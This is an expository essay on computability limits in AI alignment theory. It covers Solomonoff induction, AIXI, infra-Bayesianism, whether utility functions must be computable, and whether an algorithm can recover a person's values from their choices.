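We can work out how well the ideal mixture would predict the box. Suppose the scientists ask about the first n programs on a numbered list. As before, knowing how many of them halt is enough to find all the answers, which gives a short program that prints them:

1. Round n up to a power of two, N = 2^j, and write down j in a code that marks its own end. This takes about 2 log₂ j bits.
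2. Write down how many of the first N programs halt, which takes j + 1 bits.
3. Add a fixed routine, c bits long, that runs the N programs together until that many have halted and then prints the answers.

The total is about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c bits, which is an upper bound on the mixture's surprise. The constant c depends on the choice of U but not on n. For a million questions, N is 2^20, j takes 9 bits and the count takes 21, so the total is 30 + c. The scientists would need 114 years to ask that many questions at one per hour, and someone guessing by coin flip would accumulate a million bits of surprise. Doubling the number of questions would add only about one bit to the mixture's bound.

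Janis Barzdins proved in 1968 that, for any semi-decidable question, a program that is given n needs at most log₂ n + c further bits to produce the first n answers. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) state this lemma in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* adds that the program must be given n, because if log₂ n + c bits were always enough without it, the question would be decidable.

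So the AI in Dai's story misapplies its own prior. The mixture gives zero probability to the complete, infinite list of correct answers. But after any finite number of tests, it still contains programs that produced the same answers as the box, and it predicts the next answer from those, so the AI doesn't have to attribute the box's success to luck.

### Predictors that have to finish

The ideal mixture predicts the box so well because it is itself uncomputable. A predictor that people could run does much worse. The second half of Barzdins's lemma, as Daylight and colleagues give it, concerns descriptions that a program must decompress within a time limit. There is a semi-decidable question for which, under any computable time limit, describing the first n answers takes at least a certain fraction of n bits, and that fraction depends on the limit but not on n.

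This also applies to prediction. A computable predictor with a total surprise of L bits can compress the answers to about L bits, and someone can calculate in advance how long unpacking will take. Every computable predictor's total surprise on that question therefore grows in proportion to n. If the fraction for some predictor were one in a hundred, its total surprise over a million answers would be at least about 10,000 bits, compared with 30 + c for the ideal mixture.

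This doesn't help Dai's objection much, because the limit applies equally to every rival people could build. A computable learner can also come to trust the box without predicting its answers. One predictor in the mixture gives each answer even odds, then predicts that later events will agree with it. If the box labels a program non-halting, for example, this predictor forecasts that the program will keep running for as long as anyone watches. Each successful check raises its weight relative to a predictor that attributes the box's record to luck. The AI could then recommend buying the boxes, even though none of its hypotheses describes a halting oracle.

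### Good predictions and bad bets

In the same 2009 discussion, Dai looked for cases in which the prior does badly anyway. In one, a being with a computer that can calculate uncomputable functions always shows the bit to which the prior assigns the lower probability. Guesses based on the prior are then wrong every time, while the simple rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that the probabilities matter more than the number of errors. The surprise under the prior is at least one bit for each bit shown, but the total can exceed that of a fair-coin predictor only by a fixed amount. The prior's probabilities must therefore approach 50%, as they would for a random sequence.

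Another of Dai's examples, which needs no adversary, uses the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the longest time that a program of size n can run before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. A sequence consists of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 1/2^100.

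A person does better than an agent using Solomonoff's prior here, because the person can prove that the 0s are so rare that it is best always to bet on 1 after the first few rounds, even though the proof involves numbers that nobody can compute. Some later rounds have short descriptions, such as "twice as far along as the last 0", and for each of these the prior gives the next 0 a probability above 1/2^100. The agent therefore bets on 0 in those rounds and is wrong. It loses almost nothing each time, but it makes infinitely many of these mistakes, so its total loss has no limit.

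The game is artificial, but it shows that a fixed limit on surprise doesn't imply a fixed limit on lost reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) draws the same distinction for AIXI, which need not be read as assuming a computable world. AIXI's predictions have bounded loss without realizability, but all existing proofs that its actions are optimal require realizability. An alignment argument that relies on those proofs, and not just on accurate prediction, needs the world to be computable.

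### How uncomputable AIXI is

No program can compute AIXI's choices, whatever universal machine defines it. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a program could compute them, another program could run a world that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward at every step once it does anything else. This world is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. As AIXI learned that its current behaviour brought no reward, the value it expected from continuing would fall below w. But deviating would be worth at least w, because it would bring the maximum reward forever in that world. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it was already choosing its best action.

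How far AIXI is from being computable depends on exactly how AIXI is defined. The table lists oracles powerful enough to compute each version when the agent plans over an infinite future.

| Definition of AIXI | Exactly the best action | Within a margin ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oracle for the third halting problem | Oracle for the second halting problem |
| Recursive | Oracle for the second halting problem | Ordinary halting oracle, so limit-computable |

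Allowing a margin helps because it is hard to tell whether two actions have exactly the same value, and an agent that accepts nearly optimal actions doesn't need to. The recursive definition removes an oddity in the original, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. The original AIXI would therefore choose an action that earns 0.01 and then nothing forever over one that earns 1 just before the world ends.

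Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research. The recursive version with a margin is limit-computable, so an ordinary computer can approximate it and act on the latest approximation at any time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives another limit-computable agent, which also explores enough to satisfy a weak form of long-run optimality.

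### Approximations that never agree

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine U, and a strange choice can make strange hypotheses look simple. The usual defence is that any two such priors almost surely converge as data accumulate, since each includes the other with some positive weight. The prior is also uncomputable, and the usual reply is that real systems can approximate it, but approximations of two such priors need not converge.

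Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor rules out some computable world. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor. The predictor never does better than a coin flip on this sequence, so it gives the whole infinite sequence zero probability.

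Two approximations can rule out different worlds, but the convergence theorem applies only to predictors that agree about what is impossible. If two predictors disagree about what is impossible, at least one of them assigns a positive probability to their predictions approaching maximal disagreement, even though they see the same data. Developers could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same worlds, but that would assume more about the world than that it is computable.

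The ideal's convergence is therefore no evidence that two AI systems approximating it would reach the same view of what people want. It doesn't follow that two well-designed systems would disagree, and Putnam's sequence is tailored to a single predictor. But tailored sequences are more plausible in a world with other agents, because anyone with a copy of the predictor and somewhat more computing power can produce one.

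### Learning part of the truth

A learner inside the world always faces this problem, because it can't hold an exact model of a world that contains itself, other AI systems and billions of people. Vanessa Kosoy has said that ordinary Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". She and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to do without that belief. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) proposes learning properties of the world instead of complete descriptions.

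One such property is "every other bit is 0", which leaves the remaining bits open. Another would be that later events confirm the alien box's answers. A hypothesis of this kind is a set of probability distributions, with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent finds each plan's lowest expected reward across the set and picks the plan for which this is highest.

Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The question is chosen by an opponent who is good at predicting both the correct answers and the player's answers. The player wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to his answers thinks the bet is favourable. But he is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the opponent asks one that he gets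 wrong. He therefore loses about 48 cents on average (1.10 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4). An infra-Bayesian player considers every way the opponent might choose, sees that any bet loses in the worst case, and declines.

Planning for the worst case makes it harder to learn from observations. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In world A, it earns 1 for matching the coin. In world B, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" is the best plan because it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. But if the agent sees heads and then ignores the tails outcome, both replies have a worst case of zero, so it no longer has a reason to keep to the plan. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore keeps a record of how much the tails outcome contributes to the expected reward,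 which is 0.5 in world A and 0.25 in world B. Including those amounts makes "tails" the better reply again.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves guarantees for this kind of agent. One of its examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe objects fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe people, who may change their behaviour in response to the robot. The guarantees require the true distribution to stay within some hypothesis's set, but it may change in any way inside that set.

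The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the best reward that a true hypothesis would have let it guarantee. For two standard kinds of problem, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. A hundred times as many rounds means about ten times the regret, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

That guarantee is weaker than AIXI's, because it compares the agent's reward with the best reward that can be *guaranteed*. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind and measured how much reward it loses by being cautious. In one test the agent chooses between two levers. It knows only that the first gives a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%, and that the rates may change at every step. It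 always pulls the second, even if the first keeps giving more reward.

In another test, one lever gives higher rewards, but in risky worlds pulling it sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the right starting belief did equally well, but one that started out believing 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right starting belief. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution helped only where the Bayesian's starting belief was badly wrong. The test problems were also tiny, with few hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy do not claim that their algorithms run efficiently.

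Appel and Kosoy assume that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and observations, which leaves a further gap for value learning. An AI that is still learning what people want doesn't have a formula for this, however well it handles an uncomputable world.

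## Does a utility function have to be computable?

Plans for value learning usually assume that some program can compute what a person wants. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski disputes this. In the discussion under the essay, he says that many people who write about alignment naturally think a person's utility function must be computable "unless you think the brain is uncomputable". A similar remark by another alignment researcher around 2019 prompted the essay.

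A person's utility function may be uncomputable even if their brain is computable and a program can therefore reproduce their choices. The function takes whole worlds as its input, including places the person never visits and times after their death. The forum discussion *Does the Utility Function Halt?* gives the example of someone who wants to sort rocks into piles so that each pile's size is the number of a program that never halts. In practice, the sorter will make piles whose sizes they can prove to be right, or that pass some rule of thumb. An ordinary program could make the same piles, but no program can determine, for every pile, whether it meets the sorter's standard.

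One participant in that discussion argued that all utility functions are computable, because we could put an agent into various universes and see what it does. Testing the rock sorter this way would show which piles it makes, but not which piles are right.

For any computable agent, some computable utility function fits its choices. We can award half a point if the first action is the one the agent would take, a quarter of a point if the second is, and so on. The agent then earns the maximum score of 1 by behaving as it does. But this function counts every mistake as a success, so it would give the rock sorter full marks for a wrong pile. An AI meant to help people get what they want needs a function that distinguishes their mistakes from their successes, and finding one is a separate problem.

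### Three claims about worlds and utility

Demski's target is a view that he calls "reductive utility". It combines three claims.

1. A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. A rational agent's preferences are a function that gives each world a number.
3. Some program computes this function.

Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third. Demski later admitted that he had combined them into a false dichotomy for illustration. The first claim also complicates the utility function. If a world is a list of facts about quarks and the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the utility function has to include a way of finding them among the quarks.

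The main argument for the third claim is that an agent has to use its utility function in its calculations, and it is hard to see how it could use a function it can't evaluate. The claim also seems harmless if there are only finitely many possible worlds, because a table can list their utilities. (A utility could be an uncomputable real number, but the table can hold it to any fixed number of decimal places.) With infinitely many worlds, a table no longer works. *Does the Utility Function Halt?* numbers the possible universes and gives a simple counterexample, a utility function that assigns $1 to each universe whose number describes a halting program and $0 to the rest.

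### Why a computable utility function is continuous

Demski represents a world as an infinite string of bits, each recording whether some basic statement is true. A utility function U is computable if there is a program that, given any such string and any margin ε, prints a number within ε of the world's utility and stops.

Because the program stops, it reads only finitely many bits, say none beyond the nth. If another world has the same first n bits, the program does the same thing and prints the same number q. Both worlds' utilities are within ε of q, so they are within 2ε of each other. Since ε can be as small as we like, U is continuous.

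The same n works for every world. We call a finite string unfinished if the program needs to read past its end. If there were unfinished strings of every length, we could build a world one bit at a time, always choosing the next bit so that the string so far could be extended to unfinished strings of every greater length. The program would never stop on that world, but we assumed that it always stops. So beyond some length there are no unfinished strings. Another program can find this length by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, apply this standard result to AI systems that learn by trial and error. For any computable objective and any margin, a program can calculate a horizon after which nothing that happens can change the objective's value by more than that margin.

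### A button that can always wait until tomorrow

Requiring a utility function to be computable rules out some simple preferences. In Demski's main example, you get 10 units of utility if you press a button on any day, and −10 if you never press it. On any given day, you lose nothing by waiting until the next day.

We can write each world as a string with a 0 for every day until the press and a 1 for the day of the press. Suppose a program could compute the utility to within 1. On the string 0000…, it would have to print a number between −11 and −9 after reading some finite number of 0s, say a thousand. It would then print the same number for the world in which you press the button on day 1,001, where the utility is 10, so no such program exists.

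This utility is still limit-computable, since a program can write "−10" and replace it with "10" if the press comes.

We could try to avoid the problem by describing each world with a single bit, for "pressed at some time" or "never pressed", which would make the utility function a table with two rows. But the agent can't observe that bit. It sees only whether the press has happened so far, so it has to derive its beliefs about the bit from beliefs about an endless series of days.

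The example is artificial, but ordinary values can have the same form. Someone may want humanity never to die out, or want a certain injustice to end eventually. If the future is endless, it may be impossible to tell from any finite stretch of history whether they got what they wanted.

### Attaching values to events

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent assigns a probability P and a value V to *events*, which are statements it can think about, such as "I press the button tomorrow". The value of an event is how good the agent expects things to be if the event happens. Complete worlds need not exist at all, since it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail. The values have to agree with one another when the agent splits an event E according to whether some other event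 A happens:

V(E) = [V(E and A) × P(E and A) + V(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

The averages implied by a utility function over worlds satisfy this rule, but Jeffrey and Bolker start from the averages themselves.

Consider an agent that thinks there is a chance of 1/4 that it will press the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves a chance of 1/2 that it never will. After n days without a press, the chance that it ever presses the button is 1/(1 + 2^n), and the expected utility is

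20/(1 + 2^n) − 10.

This value is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −9.98 after ten. These values obey the rule; at the start, for example, 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−3.33) = 0. The agent can calculate all of them without finding out whether it ever presses the button. It can also see that pressing today is worth 10, so it presses today.

A short program can therefore act perfectly on a preference that no program can evaluate. Even in this simple case, a computable brain does not imply a computable utility function.

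### Letting a market set the value

The Jeffrey–Bolker rule is still hard to satisfy, because an agent may need unlimited time to notice that some of its values conflict. Demski prefers a version based on *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines the method in terms of a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

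Suppose nobody can quickly predict distant digits of π, and the market prices "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for one digit after another. A trader could sell one share for each digit and gain about five cents per share on average, with no limit to the total. To prevent this, the prices have to approach ten cents.

Traders in this market must also respond continuously to prices. Otherwise there might be no stable price for the statement "This statement is true exactly if its price is below 50 cents". A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would move the price, whatever it was. If the trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which the trader does neither.

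Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that produces such prices, so logical induction is computable. They call the algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it doesn't make decisions.

Demski suggests treating utility as one more quantity that the market prices. The agent may update its expectations in any way that traders can't easily exploit, and those expectations don't have to come from a function over worlds. He also warns that if waiting has some real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. No observation would ever refute this belief, and logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable matters. The agent would be coherent, but the people who built it might strongly object to its behaviour. Demski counts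 this as an alignment problem and offers no solution.

### When a random program presses the button

A reviewer of Demski's essay, writing on the same page, doubts that expected values will often be computable when the utility function is not. The reviewer changes the example so that the timing of the press depends on a random program. A universal machine runs a sequence of coin flips as its program, and the press happens on day n if the machine halts after exactly n steps.

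The chance of a press on any particular day is computable. In n steps the machine can read at most n coin flips, so we can try every possible sequence of them. But the chance that a press ever happens is the probability that a random program halts, which is called Chaitin's constant and usually written Ω. The expected utility is 10 × Ω − 10 × (1 − Ω), or 20Ω − 10.

No program can compute Ω, because its digits would solve the halting problem. Suppose we knew its first 100 binary digits.

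1. Run all possible programs side by side. Whenever a program of length L halts, add 1/2^L to a running total.
2. Stop when the total reaches the number formed by those 100 digits. This is bound to happen, because the total approaches Ω, which is slightly larger.
3. Any program of 100 bits or fewer that halted later would add at least 1/2^100 and push the total above Ω. So none of them will ever halt.

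The running total approaches Ω from below, but we never know how far below Ω it still is. An agent might therefore wait forever to find out whether the gamble is worth more than a sure payment.

The expected utility is 20Ω − 10 only if the probability of a press on some day has to equal the sum of the probabilities for the individual days. The averaging rule above doesn't require this by itself, because it splits an event into only two parts at a time. So the agent could consistently give "the press comes on some day" a probability of 1, however many days pass without one. Its expected utility would then always be 10, which is computable. But the agent would be certain of a press that, with probability 1 − Ω, never comes. Demski worries about the same mistake in an agent that puts off the press forever.

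Expected values can be computable when the underlying function is not, as they were with the fixed probabilities for each day. But as the review shows, moving from worlds to events doesn't make them computable in general.

### Utilities with no best plan

The reviewer also asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, since researchers don't yet fully understand agents with computable ones. Another reason for caution is that there may be no best plan if a utility function is discontinuous. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that receives a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that always waits earns nothing.

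Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function. They prove that a best policy always exists for such a function if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. A best policy can also exist when the utility function is discontinuous. Demski's button example has many, one of which is to press the button today. Even when no policy is best, an agent can choose one that is good enough. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, no policy beats acting at step 1,000 by more than 0.001.

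The argument that an agent must be able to evaluate its utility function also doesn't account for how people choose. A chess player can see that losing a queen for nothing is a bad idea without working out who would win with best play. A manager picks the cheaper of two equally good suppliers without estimating the company's profits for the rest of its existence. Comparing two options requires only an estimate of the difference between them, so everything they have in common can be ignored. An agent that gets 10 units of utility if a certain program halts, and that also likes apples, can choose the larger of two apples without knowing anything about the program.

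This works only if the options don't differ in the part that is hard to compute. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with two possible worlds that differ in one hidden bit. At each step the agent can wait or reveal the bit. Suppose an objective gives full credit for finding out the bit at any time and less for never finding it out. For any program, there is a policy that waits while the program runs and reveals the bit if it halts. The agent can follow this policy by checking at each step whether the program has halted yet. But we can't know how good the policy is without knowing whether the program ever halts. So even in this simple example, no algorithm can estimate the value of every computable policy. An algorithm might still find a good policy, such as revealing the bit at once.

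An agent's choices can be uncomputable even if its utility function is computable. AIXI's usual objective, a discounted sum of rewards, is easy to compute from a history, but no program can compute AIXI's choices because its beliefs are uncomputable.

### Utilities with no upper limit

If an agent can receive only finitely many different observations at each step, any computable utility function over its observations is bounded. For any such function, there is a fixed number of steps after which the observations so far determine the utility to within 1. There are finitely many histories of that length, and different continuations of any one of them differ in utility by at most 2. But if an observation can be any whole number, a utility function equal to the first number observed is computable and unbounded.

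*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability, as Solomonoff's prior does. It assumes that a program can compute a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. If the agent's utility function depends only on its observations, is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the function also has no lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

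The proof uses close relatives of the busy beaver numbers.

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on a numbered list prints before halting. For every computable function g, B(n) is greater than g(n) for infinitely many n.
2. For each program on the list that prints a number, construct an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far. It runs the program and then shows the agent observations worth at least the number printed. A search can find such observations, because the utility is computable and has no upper limit.
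3. The environments come from the programs by a fixed recipe, so there is a computable function g such that the environments built from the first n programs all have a probability of at least 1/g(n).
4. Whenever B(n) is greater than g(n), one of these environments contributes more than 1 to the expected utility. This happens infinitely often, so the sum never settles on a finite value.

The result applies to every policy, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), concludes that in a simpler setting, a computable utility function has finite expectations exactly when it is bounded.

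De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. The agent could consider fewer environments, or it could care about something other than its own observations, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. An uncomputable utility function can also keep expected utility finite. Suppose a history's utility is the length of the shortest program that generates it, which has no upper limit, and the agent gives the ith program on a list a weight of 1/2^i. The utility grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i, so the weights shrink much faster than the utilities grow and the expected utility is finite.

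De Blanc says the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. Adopting one involves a substantial claim about values. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are always twice as good has an unbounded utility function, and a bounded one would eventually give extra lives almost no weight.

### Discounts and deadlines

Bounding a utility function guarantees that expected utilities exist, but it doesn't make the function computable. Although the button's utility stays in the range from −10 to 10, we also have to limit how much the distant future matters to make it computable.

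The usual method is to discount. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps from now counts for γ^t times its face value. If no reward is larger than r, all the rewards from step H onwards add up to at most

r × γ^H / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, all rewards after the first 1,000 steps are together worth at most 0.0043, compared with a maximum total of 100. A program that ignores them makes an error of less than one part in 20,000. With a discount factor of 0.999, however, the rewards after 1,000 steps could be worth up to 368 out of a maximum of 1,000, and the program needs about 10,000 steps to reach the same relative accuracy.

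A computable objective also helps an agent to learn. Yang and colleagues prove that for any computable objective there is an algorithm that very probably finds a nearly optimal policy within a bounded number of computation steps. The bound depends on the accuracy required and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Their algorithm calculates the horizon and then treats the task as ending there. They had earlier shown that no algorithm can give this guarantee for objectives in a formal language that allows requirements such as "reach the goal eventually". The chance of ever reaching the goal can depend on events too rare to show up in any fixed number of trials.

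These guarantees concern the objective someone gives the agent, which may be a poor match for what they want. Suppose we replace the button's utility with −10 + 20 × 0.99^t for a press after t days, and keep −10 for no press. This function is computable and still gives 10 for pressing at once. But a press after 1,000 days is now worth about −9.999, almost the same as never pressing, while the person we are trying to help considers it as good as pressing today.

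No computable formula would solve this, because every computable function is continuous and so must give nearly the same value to "never" and to a sufficiently late press. The true utilities are −10 and 10, so the function's worst error is at least 10, or as close to 10 as we like. A function that returns 0 for every world does equally well by that measure.

A deadline makes the utility function computable. If the button stops working after a million days, a program can read a million bits and give the exact utility. The same applies to someone who says they want humanity never to die out but means that it should survive for the next billion years. If they mean it literally and the future is endless, adding a discount or a deadline changes their preference, and an AI that followed the version with a deadline could accept extinction just after it.

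## Can an algorithm recover a person's values from their choices?

Even if a person has a computable utility function, an AI still has to find it. Value learning assumes that this function exists, that the person's choices determine it, and that a program can infer it from those choices.

Researchers seldom argue for the first assumption. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human preferences and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They read and scored by hand the 94 that treat values as a central topic. Most of the 94 use people's preferences as a stand-in for values, which they don't define. The reviewers added the question of whether a paper defined values only after they saw how few did.

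The sample leans towards one family of methods because all four starting papers belong to it, and the reviewers are critics of the field. A paper could also argue that preferences have a utility function without defining values. But Smart and colleagues find that the field mostly borrows this idea from economics, where "revealed preference" theory treats behaviour as evidence of what an agent wants.

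### Computing a utility function from preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument that there is a utility function to find. They showed that if a person's preferences over *gambles* (probability distributions over outcomes) satisfy certain conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves that a utility function exists for any preferences that satisfy its axioms, but it doesn't generally provide a way to calculate that function when there are infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible income. *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) gives conditions under which a program can calculate it.

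1. The preferences are complete and transitive. Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent, and if they like Q at least as much as P, and R at least as much as Q, then they like R at least as much as P.
2. The preferences satisfy *independence*. Suppose the person likes Q at least as much as P. If a coin toss gives them Q on heads and R on tails, they like this at least as much as getting P on heads and R on tails.
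3. The preferences satisfy the *Archimedean* axiom, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. Someone who prefers a pound to nothing, and nothing to death, must accept some tiny risk of death for a pound.
4. The preferences are continuous in a computable sense. Take any simple gamble, with finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and fractions as probabilities. A program can list everything the person strictly prefers to it and everything they like strictly less, and each entry depends on the other gamble only to finite accuracy.

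The last condition makes strict preferences semi-decidable, but the program never has to confirm a tie.

Suppose staying at home has utility 0 for someone, a week in Rome has utility 1, and a week in Lisbon is somewhere in between. A gamble that gives them Rome with probability q, and otherwise leaves them at home, has utility q, so we can find Lisbon's utility by comparing Lisbon with such gambles. If we ask about one gamble at a time, we may wait forever, because no answer comes when the two options are exactly tied. We therefore run two searches at once, one to confirm that Lisbon is better than a 1/3 chance of Rome and one to confirm that it is worse than a 2/3 chance. At least one of these is true, so at least one search ends, and we can discard a third of the range. After 12 rounds of repeating this on what remains, the range is less than 0.008 wide.

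If some other holiday is better than Rome, we can compare a guaranteed week in Rome with different chances of that holiday. Lopez-Wild's proof uses such comparisons to assign a utility to every outcome and gamble. The resulting utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Continuity requires utility to be bounded. Otherwise, we could offer a 1/n chance of a prize worth n². As n grows, these gambles become harder to distinguish from no prize at all, but their expected value rises without limit. Continuity also excludes the button example.

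The method does not depend on how the person forms their preferences, so the preferences can serve as an oracle. In principle, a program could therefore learn even an uncomputable utility function, as long as every answer is correct. A real person can't always answer correctly. The rock sorter, for example, doesn't know which piles are right and could only guess.

Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If the utility function is computable and the space of outcomes is *computably compact*, then the preferences satisfy all four conditions. A space is computably compact if a program, given any infinite list of regions that together cover the space, can find a finite part of the list that already covers it. The numbers from 0 to 1 have this property, but the whole number line does not. The proof uses compactness to obtain a computable bound on the utilities, and Lopez-Wild leaves open whether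 the result holds without compactness.

The theorem covers only gambles with known probabilities, but in most real choices the probabilities are unknown. *Computable Qualitative Probability*, a companion paper by Lopez-Wild, deals with part of this problem by computing probabilities from a person's judgements about which of two events is more likely.

Economists had already studied the computability of choices without gambles. In the 1980s, Alain Lewis showed that no program can compute certain rational choice functions, which pick the best option from each of many menus. Richter and Wong (2000), in *Computable preference and utility*, cite a "recursive counterexample" to a theorem of Gérard Debreu. The theorem guarantees a continuous utility function for continuous preferences, but the guarantee can fail if everything has to be computable. Neither result conflicts with Lopez-Wild's. A choice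 function must pick the best option however close the options are, whereas an algorithm for utilities only has to approximate each value. Also, without gambles there is only a ranking of outcomes, with no measure of how much better one is than another.

### Options that are on a par

Completeness is the condition people seem to violate most plainly. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) sets out Chang's main argument using apple pie and lemon sorbet.

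Suppose a diner has tasted a pie and a sorbet and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, any small improvement to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. The diner likes the pie more with whipped cream, but still doesn't find the pie with cream tastier than the sorbet, so the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. Chang denies that the diner is missing information, because the diner has tried both desserts and only the diner's own taste matters. One could reply that people are often unsure how much they enjoy something, even while they are eating it.

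Whatever the explanation, this pattern causes trouble for the usual methods. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common model of human choice in alignment research is *Boltzmann rationality*. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The odds between two options therefore depend only on the difference in their utilities. Suppose our diner picks plain pie over sorbet half the time, and also picks pie with cream over sorbet half the time. Then all three desserts must have the same utility, and the model predicts that the diner will turn down the cream half the time. But the diner always takes it. No assignment of utilities fits these choices.

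The search procedure also fails. Suppose a week in Lisbon is on a par with every chance of Rome between 40% and 70%. The first two rounds narrow the value of Lisbon to between 1/3 and 7/9. In the third round, the program compares Lisbon with chances of about 48% and 63%, and neither search ever ends. The program can't determine whether a search that is still running will eventually produce an answer.

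Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with ranges or lists of numbers. We could give plain pie a range of 4 to 5, pie with cream 6 to 7 and sorbet 3 to 8, and count an option as better only if its whole range is higher. These ranges fit all the diner's judgements, and a program could learn such ranges, but they don't determine which dessert an AI should serve.

Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices, because a person settles them by committing to one option. A weaker conclusion is easier to defend. An AI could learn a partial ranking, act on the clear cases and leave the others to the person. It would no longer be seeking a utility function, and it could not treat a choice between two options on a par as evidence that the person values one at least as much as the other.

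A person's preferences may also change while the AI is learning them. Kanwal and Tran point to evidence that people construct their preferences through interaction, particularly with technology that adapts to them. Unlike an oracle, a person whose tastes depend on earlier questions does not give fixed answers.

### Ties that no program can confirm

An algorithm also cannot detect exact indifference in general, because it would have to tell whether the difference between two options' values is exactly zero, and no program can do that for every real number. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, makes the same point about measurement. If we can only place a quantity within some interval, we can never confirm that it equals 1.

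Suppose a prize is worth 1 + 1/2^n if a certain program halts after n steps, and exactly 1 if it never halts. The prize's value is computable, since running the program for 20 steps gives the value to within one part in a million. But a person who values the prize this way is indifferent between it and a prize worth exactly 1 only if the program never halts. A method that confirmed every such tie would decide the halting problem.

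Prasad distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being unable to compare them on the information so far. The usual expected utility theorem does not include this distinction, and Prasad shows that the theorem fails in a form of mathematics that accepts only what someone could construct or verify. The problem arises when no gamble is verifiably better than another. Ordinary logic then implies that the person is indifferent between all gambles, but nobody may be able to verify this. Prasad repairs the theorem by assuming "minimal comparability", which means that we can always establish either that the person prefers some gamble to another or that they are indifferent between all gambles.

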